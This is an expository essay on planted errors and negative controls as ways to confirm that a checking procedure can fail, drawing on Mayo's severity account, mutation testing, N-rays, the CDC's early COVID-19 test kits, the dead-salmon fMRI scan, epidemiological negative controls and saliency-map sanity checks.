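# Planted errors and negative controls: how to confirm that a checking procedure can fail

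## What does a passed check show if a wrong answer would have passed too?

A planted error is an answer, program, paper or laboratory sample made wrong on purpose to see whether a check rejects it. A negative control is a run in which the experimenter knows the effect under study is absent, so a sound procedure should report no effect. Laboratories, epidemiologists, software engineers and the builders of automatic graders for AI systems use one or the other, often under different names. They all do so because a check that accepts everything gives the same output on a right answer as a check that works.

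Suppose an AI system writes a function that it claims returns the median of a list, which is the middle value once the numbers are sorted. The system proposes testing the function on the list 1, 2, 3, and the function returns 2, as it should. But a function that returns the mean would also return 2, and so would one that picks the middle element without sorting. On the list 9, 1, 2, the median is still 2, but the mean is 4 and the unsorted middle element is 1. A correct function passes on both lists, so someone has to run a wrong function to find out which list makes the better test.

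### Terms, and a clash of names

A checking procedure, or checker, is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as an experiment, a program's test suite, a grading program, a model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. Its false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-reject rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Both faulty median functions pass when tested on the list 1, 2, 3, which is a false-pass rate of 100%, and both fail on the list 9, 1, 2, which is a rate of zero. A correct function passes on either list, so the false-reject rate is zero for both.

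Laboratories also use positive controls, which are runs where the experimenter knows the effect is present and the procedure should report it. Whether a planted error is a negative or a positive control depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is "this answer is right", the planted error is a negative control because it lacks the property sought, correctness, and a checker that reports it as correct has failed the control. If the claim is "this checker finds errors", the same run is a positive control because the checker is looking for an error and one is present.

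The phrase "false positive" is ambiguous in the same way. In papers on graders, a positive verdict usually means that the grader marked an answer correct, but in papers on reviewers it means that the reviewer reported a fault.

| What happens | Name used here | In papers on graders | In papers on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts a wrong answer | false pass | false positive | miss |
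| The checker rejects a right answer | false reject | false negative | false positive, false alarm |

A "false-positive rate of 5%" means in one literature that a check passes 5% of wrong answers, and in the other that it rejects 5% of correct ones, so anyone who carries the figure from one to the other will misread it.

### Severity

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo built an account of evidence around the problem illustrated by the list 1, 2, 3. Under her weak severity principle, there is no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it may be false. Even if the data agree with the claim, the result is what she calls "bad evidence, no test" when the method was practically bound to produce agreement. Under her strong principle, passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding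 flaws in it and found few or none.

One of her illustrations is a scandal at Duke University. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had developed a model to predict which chemotherapy a patient would respond to, and over 100 patients signed up for clinical trials based on it between 2007 and 2010. Developers normally check such a model by holding back part of the data and testing the model on it. According to a student's complaint, which became public in 2014, Potti and Nevins had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed more than half of the original ones. When Baggerly and Coombes, at a different cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. The people who made the claim had also shaped its test, as the AI system did when it proposed 1, 2, 3, and this can happen without bad faith.

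Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, state the requirement as two conditions. A hypothesis H passes a severe test T with data x₀ if:

- (S-1) x₀ agrees with H; and
- (S-2) were H false, T would very probably have given a result that fits H less well than x₀ does.

They illustrate this with a student who scores very high on a hard exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material because a student who had not would hardly ever score that high. On this view, severity is a property of the test, the result and the inference taken together. It measures how well the hypothesis has been tested, not how probable it is.

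If a checker can only accept or reject, there is one way to pass, so S-2 requires only a low false-pass rate. For one fixed program and one fixed list, the probability in S-2 is 0 or 1, because the mean function either returns 2 or it does not. The probability can fall between 0 and 1 when there are many possible wrong answers, or when the checker is a person or a model whose verdicts vary from one occasion to the next.

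Mayo also describes a test of bathroom scales that is very close to a planted error. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip abroad, and all three show a gain of four or five pounds. She has also tested the scales by standing on them with three copies of her own one-pound book, and they registered the three pounds. She argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if scales that respond properly to objects of known weight were wrong only about the object whose weight she does not know. Every use of planted errors rests on this inference from the known case to the unknown one. The inference is very strong for scales, because a scale has no means of treating a book differently from a person. But a reviewer or a language model may well treat a planted error differently from a natural one, so the inference needs separate support in those cases.

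The nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce gave a corresponding example using data with nothing to find. A Dr Playfair had noticed that the specific gravities of three forms of carbon were each a root of carbon's atomic weight, 12. He extended the formula to other elements, adjusting it after the fact in half of the cases. Peirce paired the specific gravities of elements with the atomic weights of different elements, so that any agreement had to be accidental, and found about as many agreements as Playfair had. As Mayo observes, the formula might still have been true, but Playfair's test would have passed a false formula about as often.

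### "The claim is false" is not one hypothesis

S-2 depends on what the test would have done if H were false. Critics have pointed out that this question has no definite answer. A function can fail to return the median in endlessly many ways, and its chance of passing the test depends on which way it fails.

Uchii's 2001 paper *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* makes the objection with coins. Suppose H says that a coin is fair, and the only alternatives are coins that land heads with probability 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, all equally likely. If H is false, the probability of heads is the average of the four, 0.5, the same as if H is true. Uchii wrongly thought that this equality would hold for any evidence. Two heads in a row have probability 0.25 with the fair coin and about 0.41 with the mixture. But he is still right that the probability of the data if H is false is undefined until someone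 assigns a weight to each alternative, and Mayo's approach is meant to do without such weights. According to Uchii, Mayo answers that the test must be severe against each alternative separately. He replies that the tester must then know all the alternatives in advance.

Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, raises the same weakness in another way, using the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads. This hypothesis rules out as much as a hypothesis can, since a single tail refutes it. But for any number of tosses, some coin that very rarely lands tails would probably show only heads too. For example, a coin that lands tails once in 100,000 tosses has a 99% chance of landing heads 1,000 times in a row. Dale concludes that on a strict reading of Mayo's definition, no run of tosses tests the hypothesis severely. Similarly, a program that is wrong on one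 input in 100,000 has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests.

Mayo and Spanos allow a reply, because they let "H is false" mean that a particular discrepancy is present. The severity of the test then depends on which discrepancy is meant. The same 1,000 heads are a severe test against a coin that lands tails once in a hundred throws, since such a coin would produce them only about four times in 100,000.

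van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, think that this comparison should have been in the definition from the start. Their example is the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the rival claim is that all swans are black, one white swan decides the matter. If the rival is that fewer than 80% are white, one white swan says almost nothing and it takes a large sample to separate the two. They also take up Mayo's case of a leaking cooling system, where a true mean water temperature of 153°F would be an emergency and the measurements average 152°F. The claim that the true mean exceeds 153 gets a severity of 0.16. It would get 0.16 whether the water normally runs at 150 or at 100, and van Dongen and colleagues find this absurd. The complaint seems partly misplaced, since whether to sound an alarm is a different question from whether the water has passed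 153. The swans make the point well enough alone.

Planting an error is a practical way around the objection. The tester creates an instance of one specific error and counts how often the checker passes it, without needing to know the probability that wrong answers pass in general. The faulty mean function passes on 1, 2, 3 and fails on 9, 1, 2, so only the second list exposes its error.

A pass on 9, 1, 2 shows only that the AI's function is neither of the two faulty ones. A function that returns 2 for every input passes on both lists. So does a function that sorts the list and returns the second element, which is right for every list of three numbers and wrong for most longer ones. A tester who had thought only of the mean and the missing sort would have rejected every planted error and could still accept either of these functions. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical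 inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, raise a related difficulty: statistical tests can show that data clash with a hypothesis, but the standard frequentist vocabulary has no term for positive support. Concluding that the AI's function is right requires a judgement about what other faults were likely.

### The same point as a calculation

Bayesians make that judgement explicit by giving the alternatives weights. Let p be one's confidence that an answer is right before the check, a the chance that a right answer passes, and b the chance that a wrong one passes. Then

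P(right | pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

Suppose p is 0.7 and a is 0.95. If wrong answers pass 90% of the time, the probability that a passed answer is right is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.27), or about 0.71, which is one percentage point higher than before the check. If wrong answers pass 5% of the time, the probability is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.015), or about 0.98.

| Chance that a wrong answer passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a rejection |
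|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

In the top row, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so neither a pass nor a fail is evidence about whether the answer is right. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a/b, which Bayesians call the Bayes factor. This ratio is about 1.06 when b is 0.90 and 19 when b is 0.05.

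The b in the formula is an average over all the ways of being wrong, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose half of the wrong median functions one might meet return the mean and the other half always return 2. The list 9, 1, 2 catches all the functions that return the mean and none that always return 2, so b is 0.5 and a pass leaves confidence at 0.82. Mayo declines to do this weighting and instead, as Uchii reports, asks for severity against each alternative separately. In practice, one has to estimate b from a sample of planted errors, and the estimate depends on how closely those errors resemble real ones and on who supplied them.

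Severity still has a role in the Bayesian version. Van Dongen and colleagues concede to Mayo that a Bayes factor depends only on the observed data, and is the same whether or not the experimenter tried hard to refute the claim. They locate severity earlier, in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. They measure it by the evidence a test can be expected to yield in either direction, defined as the average absolute logarithm of the Bayes factor. With the numbers above, a checker that passes 90% of wrong answers scores about 0.10 in natural logarithms, and one that passes 5% scores about 2.94. For someone deciding whether to rely on a check, Mayo and the Bayesians give much the same advice, which is to find out how the check treats wrong answers before the verdict comes in.

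### Which rejections count

A checker that rejects everything catches every planted error, so its false-pass rate is zero. Suppose a test runs a median function on 9, 1, 2 and expects 3. The test rejects a function that returns the mean, 4, and one that skips sorting and returns 1, but it also rejects the correct function, which returns 2. This is an ordinary mistake when whoever writes the answer also works out what the test should expect, so the checker also has to be run on an answer known to be right. Mayo's account of arguing from error includes this requirement, since it says the procedure must be highly capable of signalling the error "if and only if it is present".

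Counting rejections that have nothing to do with the planted error is a subtler way to make a check look better than it is. Suppose a programmer removes the sort from the median function as a planted error and accidentally misspells a variable name while editing. The program crashes on 1, 2, 3, so the test fails and the programmer counts the planted error as caught. But that list is already in order, so it can't reveal a missing sort. The same miscount can happen with human reviewers, when a referee rejects a doctored paper for its small sample without finding the doctored formula.

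*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) gives the most explicit rule against this, for Java programs. Its tool, Veritas, picks a point where the program can take one of two branches and forces it to take the same one every time. The altered copy is called a mutant, the usual term for a program with one small deliberate fault. Veritas first runs the test suite twice on the original program and keeps only the tests that pass and follow an identical path both times, which removes tests that fail at random. It then reruns the relevant tests on the original and the mutant. A rejection counts if the test passes on the original, the forced change alters the program's path, the test then fails on the mutant, and a comparison of the two paths traces the failure to that change. Timeouts, exhausted memory and failures whose cause remains unclear after the comparison do not count.

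Crashes caused by the planted fault itself are harder to classify. Rahman and colleagues count them as detections but record them separately from failed assertions. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) ran 240 test cases with and without their assertions, the lines that compare a result with the expected one. Of the 4,976 mutants that the tests caught with or without assertions, 2,515 (51%) crashed the program and needed no assertion to be caught. Such a catch shows that the test ran the faulty code, but not that it would have noticed a wrong number, which is what the mean function returns.

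There is some evidence that it matters whether a mutant is caught by an assertion or by a crash or timeout. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) describes models that use the pattern of caught mutants to locate a real fault in a program. The researchers suspected that uncaught exceptions and timeouts "may only show coincidental impacts" of a mutation. One family of their models did best at ranking the faulty method first, or among the top three, when they kept only the mutants caught by an assertion. This result is about finding faults and bears only indirectly on judging tests, but it supports reporting the two kinds of catch separately. If a test suite rejects 90% of planted errors, nearly all of them by crashing, that rate is little guide to whether the suite's expected values are correct.

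## What have runs with nothing to find revealed in laboratories and epidemiology?

The simplest negative control removes the supposed cause and leaves everything else in place. If the procedure still reports the effect, it is responding to something else. Physicists, virologists, brain researchers and epidemiologists have all caught faulty procedures this way. Researchers can easily confirm that the cause is absent on a laboratory bench, but doing so in the medical records of thousands of patients is much harder.

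### N-rays

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation he called N-rays. Many substances seemed to emit them, though green wood did not, and neither did metal soaked in ether or chloroform. Hines recounts in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that at least 30 papers had confirmed the rays within a year, while laboratories with more sophisticated methods found nothing. The detector was usually the eye of an experimenter, who sat in a dark room and judged whether a faint spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint had become brighter.

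Robert W. Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, visited the laboratory in 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. In one demonstration, the rays passed through a slit 2 or 3 mm wide and then through an aluminium prism, which supposedly spread them into a spectrum. The observer moved a thin phosphorescent line across this spectrum and reported where it brightened, claiming to notice shifts of less than 0.1 mm. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, so there could no longer be a spectrum, but the observer kept finding the bright and dark places where they had been before. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, the observer was Blondlot himself.

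In another demonstration, holding a steel file near the observer's eyes was supposed to make a dimly lit clock face easier to see. The room was light enough for the observer to notice if the file was missing, so Wood replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size and shape. The observer, who did not know about the swap, saw the clock just as well.

Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to use the rays to tell whether he had placed the prism facing left or right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. This is weak evidence, because someone guessing would be wrong three times in a row one time in eight. The readings taken without the prism are much stronger evidence, because fatigue may stop an observer from seeing a real spectrum but does not explain how he could locate one that was not there. However, Wood does not say in his letter how many of these readings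 there were, and he admits that he arrived "in a doubting frame of mind".

Wood proposed a better experiment for the laboratory's photographs, which were its only objective evidence. The photographer built up each image from five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand, and Wood suspected that he unconsciously gave one side a fraction of a second more. Instead, one person would choose between two sealed, identical-looking screens, one opaque to N-rays and one transparent, and record each choice. A second person would expose a dozen or more plates without knowing which screen was in place. Blondlot never gave up the search for N-rays, but according to the historian Mary Jo Nye, whom Hines cites, the French Academy received only one more report confirming them after Wood's letter appeared.

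### Water in the test tube

Polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA repeatedly until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers attach at either end of the stretch, and another piece, the probe, carries a dye that lights up as copying proceeds. To find a virus made of RNA, such as the one that causes COVID-19, the test first converts the RNA to DNA. Because copying can turn a few stray molecules into a strong signal, laboratories add water instead of a sample to some wells on a test plate. These wells, called no-template controls, contain all the test's ingredients but nothing to copy, so if one lights up, the signal must come from the ingredients or from contamination. A positive control cannot reveal this fault, because it contains the target and is supposed to light up.

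The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began sending its first COVID-19 test kits to state public health laboratories on 5 February 2020. The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genome, N1, N2 and N3, and if only one or two gave a signal, the result was inconclusive. The laboratories had to verify the kit before using it on patients. Within days, several reported that N3, and less often N1, gave a signal with no virus present.

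Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) published the CDC's own investigation in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*. They filled most of each 96-well plate with water and compared primers and probes from three sources.

| Source of the primers and probes | Water wells positive for N1 | Water wells positive for N3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, made for validation before the first lot | 0% | 0.5–2% |
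| CDC, first lot sent to state laboratories | 2% | 97% |
| Commercial supplier | not tested | 0.5–2% |

State laboratories probably did not see the 97% rate in February 2020. Lee and colleagues tested the first lot at about one month old and again at about 21 months, and false signals from N3 became more common as the lot aged.

The two components had different faults. For N1, the investigators sequenced the DNA copied in the wells that had water in place of a sample. About a third of the sequences matched the virus's N1 target except at four single letters, and those four differences matched a synthetic piece of DNA that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits. The validation material and later lots did not give the false signal, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the synthetic DNA had contaminated the first lot.

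The investigation found no contaminant in N3. One end of the N3 probe could stick to one end of an N3 primer, and the test then copied the joined pieces and released the dye. This happened with reagents from all three sources, including the commercial supplier, so the fault was in the design and a cleaner laboratory would not have fixed it. The water wells had shown that something was wrong with both components, but identifying the causes required sequencing and a comparison of reagents from different sources.

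In *Performance Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 PCR Assays Developed by WHO Referral Laboratories*, two tests were positive for every specimen, including the negative controls. One was the CDC's N2, for which Lee and colleagues knew of no other false signals. The lengths of the copied fragments suggested contamination for N2, and either contamination or copying of unintended sequences for the other test, but the researchers had not sequenced the fragments, so the cause remained uncertain.

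The CDC may have missed the problem before it shipped the kits partly because it ran too few water wells. If 2% of water wells give a false signal, a laboratory that runs ten has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. With 88 wells, the number on Lee and colleagues' first plate, the chance is about 83%. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the early evaluations missed the N3 fault because they used fresh reagents that nobody had yet mixed and stored together.

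The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the health department's watchdog, found that CDC had used about four different versions of its quality-control procedure and had shipped kits before finishing quality control. CDC told the auditors that using the wrong version had contributed to its failure to spot the fault.

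The two reviews differ on where the contamination may have happened. Lee and colleagues think it probably happened in the laboratory that mixed the bulk ingredients and ran the first quality tests on them. The audit reports that CDC scientists could not rule out the laboratory that made the primers and probes. Because time was short, that laboratory had departed from its usual practice and made synthetic viral material alongside them.

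Officials lost weeks to the failure while they were trying to find where the virus was spreading, as Connecticut Public (2021) reported from an internal CDC review. By the end of February the Food and Drug Administration allowed laboratories to leave out the faulty reagents, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*. Leaving out N3 did little harm. In *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, Lu and colleagues (2020) reassessed 2,437 specimens using N1 and N2 alone, and every positive and negative result stayed the same.

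### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain, which researchers use as a sign of activity. Analysis software divides the scan into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and runs a separate statistical test on each.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues presented scans of a dead Atlantic salmon. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge each person's emotion, as they would have asked a human volunteer. They then compared scans taken during this task with scans taken during rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 in each voxel, which many researchers then regarded as strict. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold, and some of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

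With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, noise alone should produce about eight false positives. Sixteen is not surprising either, since noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together. Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither correction left any active voxels, even at a very lenient threshold of 0.25. By the researchers' count, between about a quarter and two-fifths of the fMRI papers in several journals in 2008 reported main results without such a correction.

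A scan of one salmon can show that an uncorrected threshold lets noise through, but not whether a given correction keeps false positives at the intended rate. Anders Eklund and colleagues (2016) measured that rate with scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They invented task timings unrelated to what the people were doing and ran about three million group analyses. Some common methods that correct for clusters of voxels should have given a false positive in 5% of analyses, but gave one in up to 70%. Research on neural networks uses a control closer to the salmon scan, with a network with random weights in place of the fish.

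### Outcomes that a treatment cannot affect

Epidemiologists who study medical records usually cannot remove the cause as Wood removed the prism. They can compare people who took a drug with people who did not, but the comparison may suffer from confounding, in which a third factor, such as general health, influences both who takes the drug and who falls ill.

In *Negative Controls* (2010), Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen proposed that epidemiologists borrow a method from the laboratory. A biologist can leave out an essential ingredient, replace the active ingredient with an inert one, or look for an effect that the ingredient could not produce. The last two have counterparts in observational data. A negative-control outcome is something the treatment cannot affect but the confounder can. A negative-control exposure is something that cannot affect the outcome but is associated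 with the same confounder. In a study of breast-cancer screening, regular visits to the dentist could serve as the control exposure. They do not prevent deaths from breast cancer, but women who look after their health may be more likely both to see a dentist and to attend screening. If dental visits appear to protect against death from breast cancer, the analysis has probably also failed to remove the effect of health habits from its estimate for screening.

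In the best-known case, observational studies had found that older people vaccinated against influenza were much less likely to die in winter. Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over through eight years of records. They used the months before the influenza season as a negative control, since a vaccine cannot prevent deaths from a virus that is hardly circulating.

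| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 |
| During the season | 0.56 |
| After the season | 0.74 |

A ratio of 0.39 means that, before influenza arrived, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die. The likely reason is that people close to death tend not to get vaccinated. Adjusting for the illnesses in patients' records is the usual remedy for confounding, but here it moved the estimates further from 1.

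Any real benefit from the vaccine should have been largest during the influenza season, but the apparent benefit was largest before it, a pattern that the small amount of influenza circulating early does not explain. The figures show that this kind of analysis would find strong protection whether or not the vaccine gave any, which does not mean that the vaccine is useless. Dividing the in-season figure by the pre-season one does not simply remove the bias, since 0.56 divided by 0.39 is 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised deaths during the season by 44%. A better explanation is that the bias faded through the winter as the frailest of the unvaccinated died.

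The method assumes that the treatment has no effect on the control outcome and that the control outcome shares the confounding that threatens the main result. If the second assumption is false, the control will show no association even though the study is biased. For example, if frailty distorts the vaccine study, hay fever is a poor control outcome because frailty has little to do with it. Finding no link between vaccination and hay fever would not rule out bias from frailty.

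If the first part fails, the control raises a false alarm. In 1971 Jacob Yerushalmy used fathers' smoking as a control exposure in a study of whether mothers' smoking harms the fetus. Low birth weight was also more common when the father smoked, and he took this as a reason to doubt that the mother's smoking was to blame. Later research established that smoking in pregnancy does reduce birth weight. Fathers' smoking was an unsuitable control because a father's smoke can reach the mother and smokers often marry smokers.

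### Empirical calibration

One doubtful control can mislead in either direction, which is a reason to use many. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues used dozens of negative controls in *Interpreting observational studies* (2014) to measure how often standard study designs find effects that do not exist.

Schuemie and colleagues reproduced three published studies of drug safety as closely as they could. One compared patients who had fallen ill with patients who had not, another followed groups of patients over time, and the third compared periods on and off a drug within the same patient. The researchers then ran the same analyses on drugs that nobody believed to cause the outcome in question, such as bleeding in the upper digestive tract. If the usual statistics were sound, about 5% of these drugs would have shown a significant effect at p < 0.05. The share was much higher, and the researchers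 concluded that most observational studies would find a significant effect when there is none.

Their next step was to describe the errors. Each null drug gives an estimated effect, as the logarithm of a relative risk, along with a standard error for random variation. The true effect is supposed to be zero, so whatever random variation does not explain must be bias. They assumed that the biases follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. To judge a new drug, with estimate y and standard error s, they replaced the usual y/s with

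z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

The p-value from this z is the probability that a drug with no effect would produce an estimate at least that extreme, given the method's biases on other drugs with no effect.

As an invented example, suppose a study finds a relative risk of 1.6, so y is 0.47 with a standard error of 0.15. The usual calculation gives z = 3.1 and p = 0.002. But suppose the null drugs gave μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, so the method typically reports a relative risk of about 1.2 for a harmless drug, with a wide spread. The calibrated z is then 0.93 and p is 0.35, which means the method often produces results like this for harmless drugs.

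When Schuemie and colleagues applied calibration to the null drugs, the share of false findings fell to about the expected 5%. They also automatically extracted results from the published literature and estimated that at least 54% of findings with p < 0.05 would lose significance after calibration. This estimate is less certain than the null-drug results because it assumes that other researchers' studies, which used other data, have similar biases.

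Some of the supposedly harmless drugs may do harm that nobody has noticed. With dozens of controls, a few such mistakes usually make the method too cautious. Suppose that 5% of the null drugs in the invented example really double the risk. The fitted mean rises, the distribution widens, and the calibrated p-value goes from 0.35 to about 0.47. If the same 5% really halve the risk, the mean falls, the distribution widens, and the p-value stays at about 0.35. The mistake doesn't make a spurious result look significant in either case, though it may well hide a real one.

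Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) raised a more serious problem, that calibration assumes the drug under study is biased in the same way as the null drugs. Doctors may prescribe it to quite different patients, and testing more null drugs cannot settle whether the assumption holds. In their simulations, mild departures from the assumption made calibration too cautious, while severe ones let through false findings at more than the stated rate. Calibration also made real harms considerably harder to detect. A drug regulator may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed harm, and would then want to see the fitted distribution of bias alongside the ordinary estimate, not just a calibrated p-value.

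### Algorithms that predict the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies the idea to algorithms that score people, for instance for university admission. Developers often train these algorithms on a stand-in for what they care about, such as grades instead of success. An algorithm can predict the stand-in accurately even if it has mainly learned to recognise race or sex. Coston therefore picks an outcome that the algorithm should not predict and uses it much like a negative control.

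Even a sound algorithm could predict this outcome to some extent, because race may be correlated with grades for historical reasons. The algorithm passes if it predicts the legitimate outcomes better than the forbidden one by a statistically significant margin. Coston first recalibrates the scores separately for each outcome, so that they become probabilities of high grades, of being white, and so on. She then calculates each person's prediction error, or loss, on each outcome and tests whether losses tend to be larger on the forbidden one. She designed the procedure as a severe test in Mayo's sense, meaning that an algorithm that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the legitimate ones should rarely pass. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

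Her main example is a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and undergraduate grades. It passed the test for gender but failed it for race. Of four outcomes (first-year grades, final grades, passing the bar exam and race), race had the smallest loss for 91% of people. A second model, trained so that an adversary could not recover race from its internal representation, also failed. On COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, the test could not establish that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. The same comparison for race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 against 0.025.

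The law-school figures need care, because 93% of the people in the data were white. If the procedure were given random numbers instead of the model's scores, recalibration would turn them into a 93% probability of being white for everybody, and a probability of about 50% for above-median first-year grades. With the logarithmic loss that Coston uses, the loss on race would be 0.07 for every white person, against 0.69 on grades. Random numbers would appear to "predict" race better than first-year grades for 93% of people. Coston intends the recalibration to remove differences due to base rates, but this difference remains after recalibration.

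A measure that base rates do not distort still supports her conclusion about the first model. It is the probability that the model scores a random person who has the attribute higher than a random person who lacks it, with 0.5 meaning chance. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for the first-year grades that the model was trained to predict. The second model's failure is harder to interpret because its scores correlated less strongly with race than with any of the legitimate outcomes.

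The same imbalance can also produce a false pass. Most of the students passed the bar exam, while gender is closer to an even split, so a constant guess has a lower loss on bar results than on gender. If the two losses are compared directly, random scores would appear to predict bar results better than they predict gender, although they predict neither. Comparing each loss with that of a constant guess would largely correct this, and a trial run on random scores would have revealed the problem.

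## Do explanation methods tell a trained network from a randomised one?

A neural network that classifies pictures turns the pixels into a score for each class, such as "bird" or "fish", through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them until the scores are mostly right. A saliency map is a second picture of the same size that marks how much each pixel in the first mattered to a score. An engineer might use one to find out whether a network recognises boats by their hulls or by the water around them. Usually nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so people may trust a method just because its maps highlight sensible things.

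Most methods start from the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two images. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network as usual, but sets negative values to zero on the way, which makes the picture cleaner. GradCAM gives a coarser map, based on the last layer that still has a spatial layout, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation one.

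### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tried explanation methods on networks that had learned nothing useful. This kind of control is a randomised baseline, in which the tester runs the same procedure on a system after destroying what it had learned.

For their first test, the researchers made a map of an image from a trained network, replaced weights with random numbers, and made the map again. They replaced the weights in every layer at once, in a cascade, or in one layer only. The cascade starts at the top layer, nearest the output, and works down until no trained weights are left. It took 17 steps in Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Replacing one layer at a time while keeping the others trained shows which layers a map depends on.

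For their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of these labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argue that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

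A water control in PCR gives a yes-or-no result, but a saliency method always returns a map, so the tester has to decide how similar the maps from the trained and randomised networks are. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

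| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
| GradCAM | changes | changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | signs change, but the object's outline remains | signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |

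The researchers concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass the test, while guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values in the maps. With signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the maps remained similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph.

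### Why maps of a random network look convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Viewers find an outline of a bird convincing because the network ought to respond to the bird, but they would see much the same outline if the network had learned nothing. Judging the map by eye is therefore not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

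Adebayo and colleagues use a one-layer network to show how random weights can produce edges. The network slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the nine weights and on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, all the positions give the same result, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some positions give a positive result and others do not, so the gradient differs from that of the sky. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

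Multiplying by the input can have the same effect. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so gradient × input is zero there whatever the gradient is. The resulting map has the shape of the digit even if the gradient is pure noise.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by running integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. After they randomised the weights of an Inception network, the SSIM between old and new maps was about twice as high with the multiplication as without it. When they repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones, both versions of the map changed almost completely. BERT receives each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the importance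 of these numbers for each word, so positive and negative values largely cancelled out. The experiments were small, with averages over ten examples, but they show that a method that fails this check on photographs can still pass it on sentences.

### Is the fault in the method or the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps of a trained and a randomised network may be alike because both are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so if the randomised network responds to the digit at all, faithful maps of both networks highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses to compare the maps.

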